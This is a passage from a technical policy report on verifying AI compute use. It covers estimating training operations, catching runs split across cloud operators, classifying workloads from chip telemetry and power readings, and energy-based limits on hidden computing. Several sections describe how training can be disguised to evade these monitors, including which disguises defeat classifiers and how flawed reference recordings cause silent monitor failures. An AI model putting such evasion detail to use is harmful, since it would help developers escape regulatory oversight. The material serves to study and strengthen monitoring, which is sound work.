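For a large, well-run training job, 40% of the chips' peak speed is a reasonable guess. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also assumes 40%. Other work can be far less efficient. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, it assumes at most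 20%, because the model spends much of the time generating those attempts. At 10%, the 32,000 chips would perform only 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers.

The number format can affect the estimate more than the achieved fraction does. An operator that assumes 16-bit numbers when the customer is using 8-bit ones will miss half the operations. When a customer mixes formats, the Joint Research Centre recommends using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overestimate the total but is unlikely to hide a large run.

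### Replacing the guess with a measurement

Heim and colleagues suggest several measurements that could replace the assumed fraction, including the chip's counters, the data moving to and from its memory, and its power draw. They warn that power draw doesn't rise in simple proportion to the number of calculations. A reading of how "busy" a chip is can also mislead, since a chip may be busy for a full hour while working at a third of its peak speed.

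Avellar and Grunewald would let operators assume a standard value for the achieved fraction when they have no measurement. In their proposed audits, an operator adds up each customer's jobs, checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed, and reports the result twice a year. The check should catch a job missing from the list, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the achieved fraction.

Even a perfect count of the operations chips perform could differ from an honest developer's figure, because chips often throw away intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may have done nothing wrong, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope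 of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let EU developers leave out these repeated calculations when they estimate the computing behind their own models.

The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. In the 16-bit column, the values in the 30% and 50% rows are both within 30% of 10^26, so an operator's guess may be accurate enough for this purpose if it is based on the right number format.

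Developers can also estimate the total without looking at the chips, by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. When the Joint Research Centre compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

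An operator normally can't use this second method, because it knows neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data. A regulator with the developer's declaration could use both methods. Suppose a developer says it used the 32,000 chips for 90 days to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. That training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, only 2.4% of what the chips could have done at full speed in that time. The chips were either unusually idle or also doing other work, and the regulator would have good reason to ask which.

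### One rental, many models

Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total computing use is only an upper limit on what went into any single model, since the customer could have used the same chips to train one large model, train many small ones or serve users.

The limit works well for ruling customers out. The customer with 64 chips in the earlier example would need almost 50 years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Unless that customer has more chips elsewhere, an operator can rule it out as the source of a run that size.

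A high total is much weaker evidence that a customer has trained a large model. *Piccolo* (2026) describes a project that made 647 training attempts in about 6,300 chip-hours, or less than ten chip-hours per attempt, and puts the total at 2.8 × 10^21 operations at peak speed. Large companies also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than training the final model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These rough estimates measure money rather than operations and leave out the chips that serve users, but they suggest that a large AI company's total could easily be five or ten times its largest run.

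One response is to account for all the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which an operator shows what its chips were doing, adds up the verified uses, and compares the total with the computing the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden run, nobody has to find out how the rest was used.

This only works if somebody verifies the declared uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference but is using all of it for one training run. The connections between the machines might reveal this. A claim that several successive training runs were unrelated would be harder to disprove.

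There is also some disagreement about which computing counts toward a model's total. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100. It doesn't count failed experiments or safety tests. The Joint Research Centre would generally leave out computer-generated training data, though it acknowledges that the AI Act mentions such data. The operator records the same chip-hours under either rule. If the developer bought the examples from another AI company, the computing took place on machines that the developer's cloud operator may know nothing about. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that even the developer may then know only what it paid.

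### Runs divided among operators

If four operators each supply a quarter of a run of 10^26 operations, each will record 2.5 × 10^25, and none will see a total above the threshold. The same can happen at a single operator if the customer uses several accounts under different names.

Using several sites or suppliers isn't suspicious in itself. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and Google has data centres of its own. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI and Google have already trained models across more than one data centre. They expect this to become more common because it is hard to find enough electricity for a very large cluster in one place.

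Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that operators could catch a customer who splits a training run to avoid the rules. Each operator would first sort its large workloads by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between the machines. If all three are above set limits, or the customer declares the workload as training, the operator would record it as training. If only one or two are above the limits, the operator would record it as "potentially training".

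The operators then share these records with each other or send them to a central body, which adds up each customer's workloads. It combines workloads that ran one after another. It also combines workloads that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, since the parts of a divided run normally have to send each other updates. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

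The scheme needs operators to identify customers reliably. Seferis and Fist suggest that shared records could protect privacy by using customer numbers instead of legal names. But every operator would have to give the same company the same number, even if it rented machines through different subsidiaries. Seferis and Fist aren't very worried about this and rely on the identity data that operators already collect, much of which a customer can falsify. Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic. They say divided runs will be hard to detect unless operators share information, and that work on identity checks and monitoring isn't keeping up.

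For the sharing, Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform like the ones that financial institutions use to compare signs of fraud.

Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten operators can train a frontier model, which makes sharing much easier to organise. But the problem they want to solve is a run divided among operators, and an operator can supply one part of a run without being able to train the whole model. The scheme would therefore have to include smaller operators too.

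They acknowledge that the scheme could fail if developers learn to train the parts of a frontier model almost independently, because there may be too little traffic between the parts to show that they belong together. When they wrote, researchers had done something similar only with far smaller models. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could respond if such methods improve. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the size at which monitoring begins, which would mean watching more customers. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

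### Does the scheme depend on recognising training?

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that the defence against splitting a training run across operators "collapses" if customers can disguise training as something else, because each operator has to recognise the part on its own machines.

Seferis and Fist have a partial answer. A customer can add pointless activity to a training run but can't remove the calculations the training needs, so a large enough workload will exceed at least one of the limits, whatever it looks like. This is a good argument, and it means operators could flag large workloads even if they couldn't tell training from a weather simulation.

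Seferis and Fist suggest limits that would cause many false alarms. They would flag any workload that reaches 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold, in order to catch the parts of a divided run. At 40% of peak, about 320 chips would reach that level in 90 days. Renting them would cost one to two million dollars at the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and many companies can afford that. Seferis and Fist also want the limit on speed to be low enough that a frontier model would take at least three years to train below it. For a model that takes 10^26 operations, that limit is about 2,600 chips. Any single workload on more chips than that would lead to an inspection, even if it ran for only a week.

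Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay for frontier training, but their proposed limits would also catch many customers who couldn't afford it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing probably goes to users other than the leading developers. Adding up successive workloads would cause more false alarms, because a company that runs hundreds of unrelated experiments can reach the same total as one that has divided a single large run. Seferis and Fist haven't tested the scheme on real customer records, so nobody knows how many inspections it would cause.

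They also say little about how an inspector who can't read the customer's code would tell a hidden training run from a physics simulation.

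## Can readings from the chip reveal that a model is being trained?

An operator that can't read a customer's code may still be able to measure the activity of the customer's chips second by second. A chatbot, a physics simulation and a training run can all keep a chip busy, but their readings rise and fall in different patterns. Workload classification means inferring the type of task from such readings.

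### What training does to a chip

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors in those predictions to calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the errors. The chips then use the gradients to update the weights and start on the next batch. Inference needs only the forward pass.

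The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a customer can't avoid this extra computing, because training requires the backward pass. But an operator can't measure the ratio directly, because it doesn't know how much text the chip has processed, and training on one page uses roughly as much energy as reading three.

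The timing of the work is more useful. Training updates the model's weights in every cycle, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) found that this update makes training particularly easy to recognise in a chip's power draw. Chips that train one model together also have to combine their gradients, which produces regular bursts of traffic between them. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet and keep the chips' cores almost constantly busy, whereas the load from inference usually varies. Training also needs more memory than inference, as *TIDE* (2026), a paper on making better use of AI chips, points out.

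The most direct sign of training would be a change in the model's weights, because training keeps rewriting the memory that holds them and inference doesn't. Heim and colleagues considered watching for such changes but judged in 2024 that it wasn't yet possible.

Readings from a single moment aren't enough to show that a chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested one type of H100 in 286 set-ups that involved no training, and measured how many calculations the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio was in the range typical of training. A language model reading a prompt can match training almost exactly on this measure. A classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

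### Declare, classify, follow up

Heim and colleagues suggest that an operator could classify frontier workloads like this:

1. The operator lists the types of cluster it rents out that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each type, and records readings from the chips and the network. Operators with similar clusters could pool their records.
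3. It uses the records to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, that separate one type of workload from another.
4. When a customer wants such a cluster, the operator checks who the customer is and asks for a declaration of what it will run.
5. The operator compares the declaration with the classifier's result and looks further into doubtful cases.

The customer's declaration makes detecting training much easier. Most large AI companies would presumably declare their training openly, since training models is their business, so the operator would need a classifier only for customers who declare something else.

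Heim and colleagues say little about how the operator would investigate further. The operator still couldn't read the code, so it would probably have to ask the customer for an explanation and some evidence. Heim and colleagues warn that a classifier would go out of date. The readings depend on the model's design, the training method and the chips, so operators would have to keep adding new examples as these change.

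### 95% accuracy on an older cluster

When Heim and colleagues wrote, some of the best evidence came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented readings from 3,430 AI jobs on V100s, an older type of NVIDIA chip. The readings covered seven measures for each chip, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. The challenge for other researchers was to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a job was using from about a minute of readings.

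Their best method was right 93% of the time when given a minute of readings from the middle of the job. With the first minute, its accuracy fell to about 82%, possibly because many jobs begin the same way, by loading and preparing data. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then got above 95% by summarising readings from the whole job.

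The 95% shows that simple readings contain a lot of information, and Heim and colleagues cite it as a sign that workload classification can work. But all 3,430 jobs were training jobs, so the study didn't test whether a classifier could tell training from inference. The score may also be too high. Weiss and colleagues randomly divided 19,481 chip records into one set for building the classifier and another for testing it. Many jobs used several chips, and the paper doesn't mention keeping each job's records in the same set. Some test records may therefore have been near-copies of records used to build the classifier.

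Heim and colleagues give three other reasons for doubting that results like this carry over to frontier AI. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than real customers' would be. They had also used only a few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

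### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari's study of June 2026 is much closer to what an operator would need. They built a classifier to decide whether a chip is training a model, using nine readings that recent NVIDIA chips provide without slowing down. These are:

- how busy the cores are, and how busy the memory is
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the cores and the memory
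- the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the server

They recorded each reading once a second. None of them contains any of the customer's code, weights or data.

The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers tried to disguise what the chip was doing. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights.

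The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. They then used these numbers to train a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window as "training" or "not training" by comparing some of the numbers with thresholds, and the forest combines the trees' results.

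The method proposed for practical use has two forest classifiers. The first detects whether a workload is AI. The second detects whether it is training, and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use so that it depends less on the type of chip.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

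These figures cover nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but the classifier had usually learned from other runs of the same workloads. In a test using only undisguised workloads, average accuracy was 97.6% on workloads that the researchers had left out of the training data. This figure is more relevant to an operator, because customers will bring software the operator has never tested. Accuracy was at least 99.4% on a chip model left out of the training data, though the classifier had learned from similar workloads on other chips.

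Later papers, such as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), cite the 98.2% figure as evidence that chip readings can identify training. It is good evidence for single servers, but a cloud operator's situation would differ in several ways.

No test used more than eight chips, all in one server. The customer with 64 chips has eight such servers, and a frontier developer has thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain easy to recognise, because the chips have to exchange so much data. This is plausible but untested. They also say the classifier learned to recognise traffic on the NVLink connections between chips. None of the nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier must have detected its side effects on those readings.

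The tests also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. These services are probably among the most common honest workloads on large AI clusters. A popular chatbot might keep its chips almost as steadily busy as a training run does, so the false-positive rate in a real data centre could be well above 3%. The tests didn't cover chips from other makers either, such as Google's TPUs.

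Operators would also have to take readings more often. Google's agent collects GPU counters every 60 seconds by default, so many 30-second windows would contain no reading. Nine readings a second from 64 chips over 28 days would still fill only about 11 gigabytes. Trustworthy readings are harder to get, because under passthrough the tenant controls the driver that normally supplies them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can forge the readings.

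### When the customer disguises the training

Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and improved the classifier after each round. To see how well it would work on a new disguise, they trained it on examples from other families and tested it on the family they had left out.

| Disguised training of a kind the classifier had not seen | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
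| Families that spread training over several chips (4) | At least 99.6% |
| Families below 90% (5) | 43%, 59%, 80%, 87% and 87% |
| Families designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier (2) | 43% and 87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads detected less than 20% of the training in several families and none in one. An operator following Heim and colleagues' procedure would therefore need to include disguised training among its known workloads.

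Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the side trying to detect training has the advantage. The results for several chips support this, and large models need several chips. But they invented the disguises as well as building the classifier, so their 92.2% is an average over only the disguises they thought of. A company with a lot of money at stake might think of a better one, and it would need only one that worked.

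Cost might still deter companies from disguising training. Heim and colleagues suggest that disguising a workload makes it less efficient, which could be too expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. Rahman and Tajdari agree, but they don't say how much the most successful disguises would slow training.

### How many alarms would be false?

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose customers have declared 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and 100 of these declarations are false. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs, the classifier will flag 98.9% of the 100 hidden training jobs, or about 99. It will also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 correctly declared jobs, or about 303. About three out of four of the operator's 402 or so alarms will therefore be false.

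In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. In a cloud, undeclared training would probably be rare, so a larger share of the alarms would be false ones set off by other jobs. The table shows how the example changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Hidden training jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
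|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden jobs among 10,000 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Only 10 hidden jobs among 10,000 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| The customers use the disguise with 43% detection | 43 | 303 | 12% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.3%, with the same recall | 99 | 30 | 77% |
| Operator checks only the 500 largest jobs, which include all 100 hidden ones | 99 | 12 | 89% |

Checking only the largest jobs is both the most helpful improvement and the easiest to make. An operator knows from its billing records how many chips each customer has, and a law about frontier models needn't cover someone with a single chip. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter for the same reason.

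The forest estimates the probability that each window is training, and the operator can also choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low threshold, and a cloud operator to prefer a high one to avoid bothering legitimate customers. The two could disagree over the threshold if the operator runs the classifier on the regulator's behalf.

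A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 303 false alarms to about nine and keep 98 of the 99 true ones, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Running the same classifier on the same job again probably wouldn't do this, because an inference service that looks like training today is likely to look like training tomorrow. Evidence of a different kind, such as network traffic or the customer's own explanation, would be better.

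So far, the example has treated rates for 30-second windows as rates for whole jobs. A chip that runs for 28 days produces 80,640 windows, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 2,470 of them would look like training even if the customer were honest. The operator therefore can't raise an alarm over one window, but it could require most of a job's windows to look like training. This would remove nearly all false alarms if the errors were scattered at random. If they were concentrated in a few types of work, though, honest customers doing that work would be flagged repeatedly. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the errors were distributed, so the real number of false alarms could be far lower or somewhat higher than 303.

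### More detailed counters

A chip's performance counters give more detailed readings, such as how many calculations each small program on the chip performs and how much data it loads. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses these counts to check a model's size during inference. According to the project's software page, sept-usc's *Wave*, the researchers tested whether the method could confirm that a model was at least, or at most, as large as claimed. A customer who pays for answers from a large model could use such a check to catch a seller that had switched to a smaller, cheaper one.

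*Wave* therefore answers a question that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can't, but it wasn't designed to detect training. It would also make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, according to Rahman and Tajdari, who put the extra running time at 1,200% to 5,300%. The method collects its readings with a tool that programmers use to find out why their code is slow, and it is too slow to leave running on a commercial cluster. Occasional checks would be more practical. The project's own tests of minimum size generated only two tokens for each model.

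### When nobody trusts the chip or its owner

Rahman and Tajdari's method fails if somebody can change the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues look for evidence that would remain reliable even if the owner controlled both the server and the software on the chip. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

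They tried four types of puzzle:

- a search through many random guesses, which uses the general-purpose cores and memory
- the multiplication of very large matrices, which uses the parts of the chip that do most of the work in AI models
- a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before
- a calculation on a large block of random data that the chip has to keep in its own memory

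The memory test used 60 gigabytes of random data stored on an H100. The answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the server's main memory, a delay that is easy to measure. When the chip also ran a language model with 72 billion weights, the model and the data didn't both fit, so the answers came late. In the matrix test, larger models caused longer delays.

These puzzles measure how busy or how full a chip is. Monfared and colleagues tested them on chips running language models, but didn't try to distinguish inference from training. They set no thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so nobody can repeat the base-rate calculation for their method. The method would probably be most useful for checking a claim that a chip is idle.

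The first three types of puzzle run continuously, use extra power and slow down the customer's work. The memory test has little effect on power or speed because the verifier sends challenges only occasionally, but its data takes up about three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. An operator could hardly ask paying customers to give up that much. Monfared and colleagues also acknowledge that another chip of the same model could answer the puzzle instead, which would matter in a data centre with thousands of identical chips.

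### What the word "training" leaves out

In the earlier example, a customer with 64 chips is fine-tuning a language model on malicious software. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the chips were training a model, not which model, on which files or for what purpose.

For some laws, an operator might need to know little more than the type of task. If developers have to report every training run above a certain size, an operator needs to know only that a customer is training a model and roughly how much computing the customer is using. Rahman and Tajdari had such rules in mind, including a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference.

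People can also do harm with inference. If a criminal runs a finished model to write malicious software or break into computers, a classifier that labels the work "inference" is correct. The amount of computing gives a rough idea of scale, because a customer with more of it can run more copies of a model or run them faster. For this reason, Heim and colleagues suggest that very large deployments of a dangerous model might need closer oversight. An operator could identify a very large deployment from its records but would need other information to know that the model was dangerous.

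### Reinforcement learning

The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference, even though the purpose is to train the model.

Rollouts can take up a large part of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) timed the first 60 training steps of a model with 32 billion weights. Generating rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model wrote longer answers. A 30-second window from such a run might contain only inference.

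Large developers often run training and inference on different chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run of about four weeks on roughly 10,500 NVIDIA GPUs. Chips doing inference outnumbered chips doing training by between 3.9 and 5.4 to one, so 16% to 20% of the chips were training at any time. A classifier that assessed each chip separately would label at least four fifths of the chips in this training run as inference, even if it classified every chip correctly.

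This could lead an operator to badly underestimate how much computing went into the model. Before the reinforcement learning, the developer had trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 chip-days. The reinforcement learning took about 294,000 more. An operator that counted only the chips it had classified as training would find about 180,000 to 195,000 of the nearly 430,000 chip-days and miss more than half. In 2024 Heim and colleagues concentrated on the main training run and treated reinforcement learning as a way of refining a finished model with a smaller set of data. For a model like Beam, that approach would leave out most of the chip-time.

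Classifying the run as a whole is also difficult. In the system *TIDE* describes, a single chip switches between generating rollouts and training, so its label would keep changing. *ROSE* (2026) proposes moving some of the rollouts to chips that normally answer users' questions, which may be in another data centre. The operator of that data centre would see the same kind of work as before and might not know that it was contributing to a training run.

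Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads, and nobody seems to have published a test of a training classifier on reinforcement learning. It may be detectable, because the chips that generate rollouts need new copies of the weights as training goes on, while a chip that serves users can keep the same weights for weeks. An operator could look for large transfers that arrive at regular intervals at chips that otherwise seem to be doing inference. A company might also load new models onto its chips for ordinary reasons, so this method could raise false alarms, and nobody knows how often.

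## Can electrical measurements check what an operator declares?

Suppose an operator tells a regulator that 64 of its chips are answering users' questions, but the regulator suspects they are training a model. Readings from the chips can't show which is true, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay ones recorded while the chips were answering questions. The regulator could instead measure the chips' electricity use with its own instrument.

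### A coil around the cable

A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire that clips around a cable. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field produces a small voltage in the loop. A recorder can use this voltage to calculate how the current rises and falls.

The signal goes straight from the coil to the verifier's recorder, so no program on the server can rewrite it. The operator can still change the current by changing what the chip does, but only by running the altered workload and using the resources it requires. Someone could also physically tamper with the coil. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* acknowledges that a verifier would need physical access, protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

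The coils in the studies described here respond only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second. They record the pattern of the current but not its steady level, so they can't replace an electricity meter.

### Recognising training from the current

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp reported on 930 five-second electrical recordings from one NVIDIA H200, taken at about 10 million readings a second. Seventeen freely available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, each ran inference and three kinds of training: ordinary fine-tuning, a method called LoRA that trains only a small set of added weights, and a version that processes several batches before each weight update. The other recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers and copying memory, and included an idle chip.

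Two random forests sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, using only the pattern of the current and not its size. They were 97% accurate on models that were not in their training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

The current dropped briefly during the weight update, which made training recognizable. The drop probably occurs because the chip spends most of the update moving weights to and from memory. The current is steadier during the forward and backward passes. Most of the useful signal changes slowly enough for a cheaper recorder to capture, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256.

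Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the forests on each disguise after fitting them to recordings of the other three. The forests detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the other. An extra test for the drop in current raised the lowest result to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

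They designed the extra test for the disguise that the forests had failed to detect, so it might do worse against a new disguise. They also recorded inference only while the model processed prompts, not while it generated answers, although a chatbot does both.

### Checking the work against the declaration

A classifier looks for forbidden work, so the regulator has to guess how an operator might disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described the alternative of recording the permitted work on the operator's own chips and flagging anything that looks different. To escape detection, hidden training would then have to look like the declared work, rather than just unlike training.

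Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of current recordings and a language model with 168 million weights. The method works like this:

1. The verifier records the chip doing each kind of permitted work, in this case reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.
2. Software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 numbers.
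3. An isolation forest learns from these windows by dividing them at random, again and again. An unusual window is soon separated from the rest, which gives it a high score.
4. The verifier sets a threshold from separate recordings of permitted work, so that 5% of their windows score above it.
5. During monitoring, a new window begins every second. The alarm goes off when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

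On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results for a method that had seen no examples of training. However, the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but Kimpson estimates that a test this short can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour. In 47 of the 188 episodes, the alarm was already on when the episode began. All the test-day episodes used the same disguise, and nobody adjusted it to fool this monitor.

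Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be too many for a larger system. If each of the 64 chips had its own coil, and each coil gave false alarms at that rate, the regulator would get about 4,900 of them in 28 days.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran non-AI workloads, and it flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its weight updates. The cause might also be innocent, such as a mistake or an urgent job. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an inquiry but don't prove a violation.

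A classifier's alarm is more informative, but the classifier may not work on another company's workloads. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The forests trained on examples of disguised training caught a difficult hidden run, but they also labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training. The forests trained without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading, but missed the hidden run completely. Differences in recording equipment may partly explain these errors.

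### Loud and silent failures

Checking measurements against a declaration depends on the reference recordings. Kimpson divided them into a fitting set, used to train the forest on permitted work, and a threshold set, used to decide how unusual a window must be to count against the operator. An inspector could forget to record a permitted workload, or the operator could secretly train a model during the recording.

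| Fault in the recordings | Effect on hidden training | Alarms on permitted work | Result of a test with known training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monitor detects all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours | Alarm, as it should be |
| Both sets contain only text generation | Monitor detects it, but is usually in alarm already | Almost constant when the chip is idle | Hardly needed, since the fault is obvious |
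| Fitting set contains only text generation, threshold set also contains an idle chip | Monitor misses all 188 episodes | None | No alarm, which reveals the fault |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Monitor misses the run that looks most like inference | No more than usual | Alarm, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training makes up 7% of the fitting set | Monitor misses ordinary fine-tuning | No more than usual | No alarm for ordinary fine-tuning, but an alarm for LoRA |

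Kimpson calls a failure "loud" if it causes alarms on permitted work. When the recordings contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor with this many false alarms would be unusable, but the alarms would also keep people from trusting it by mistake.

A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor seems to be working. When the forest was fitted without data from idle chips, it gave idle windows high scores. Adding those windows to the data used to set the threshold raised the threshold above their scores and above the scores of training workloads, so the monitor did not flag them.

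Testing a monitor on known, undisguised training can expose a failure, but a monitor that passes can still miss disguised training. The monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training, so it would have failed this test. But undisguised training looks very different from inference, which makes it easier to detect than disguised training. When the data used to set its threshold included a little training, Kimpson's monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of the run that most resembled inference.

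A useful test must therefore include training that resembles permitted work as closely as an operator's hidden training might. The verifier still has to think of possible disguises, but only to test the monitor. It also has to make sure the operator can't train anything during the recordings. Kimpson notes a similar problem in checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template is genuine.

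### How much computing can an energy reading hide?

A verifier might also use an ordinary power meter to check how much computing an operator has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple sum:

energy used = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter measures the total energy the chip uses, including overhead, which is the energy used for anything other than calculations. The operator declares a number of operations, and the method assumes these operations really ran. The verifier doesn't know the energy per operation, because it depends on the number format, the data, and the chip's clock speed and voltage.

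On an NVIDIA A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, because honest work could use that much. If the declared operations use only 1.10, the operator has 1.09 picojoules left over from each. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator can hide about two of them for each declared operation. The overhead is also uncertain by 41 watts, which leaves room for more hidden work.

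The hidden work must also fit into the chip's spare time. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 116% of what the chip could have done on 16-bit numbers in the same period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. It also uses the energy figure for multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. The researchers therefore ran pairs of workloads that used the same energy, one fully declared and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, still far too much for a verifier to ignore.

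The limit on hidden work would fall to 34% if the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own chips and knew the clock speed of the operator's chip. Without the clock speed, which no available method can establish from outside, the limit stays near 100%. If the verifier could also assume that any hidden work resembled real language-model calculations, the limit would be about 7%, or 6% with a tighter estimate of the overhead. These figures are for a single chip, and there is no equivalent calculation yet for a data centre. If the 6% limit also applied to a cluster of 32,000 chips, the meter could miss the work of about 1,900 of them.

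### From one chip to a data centre

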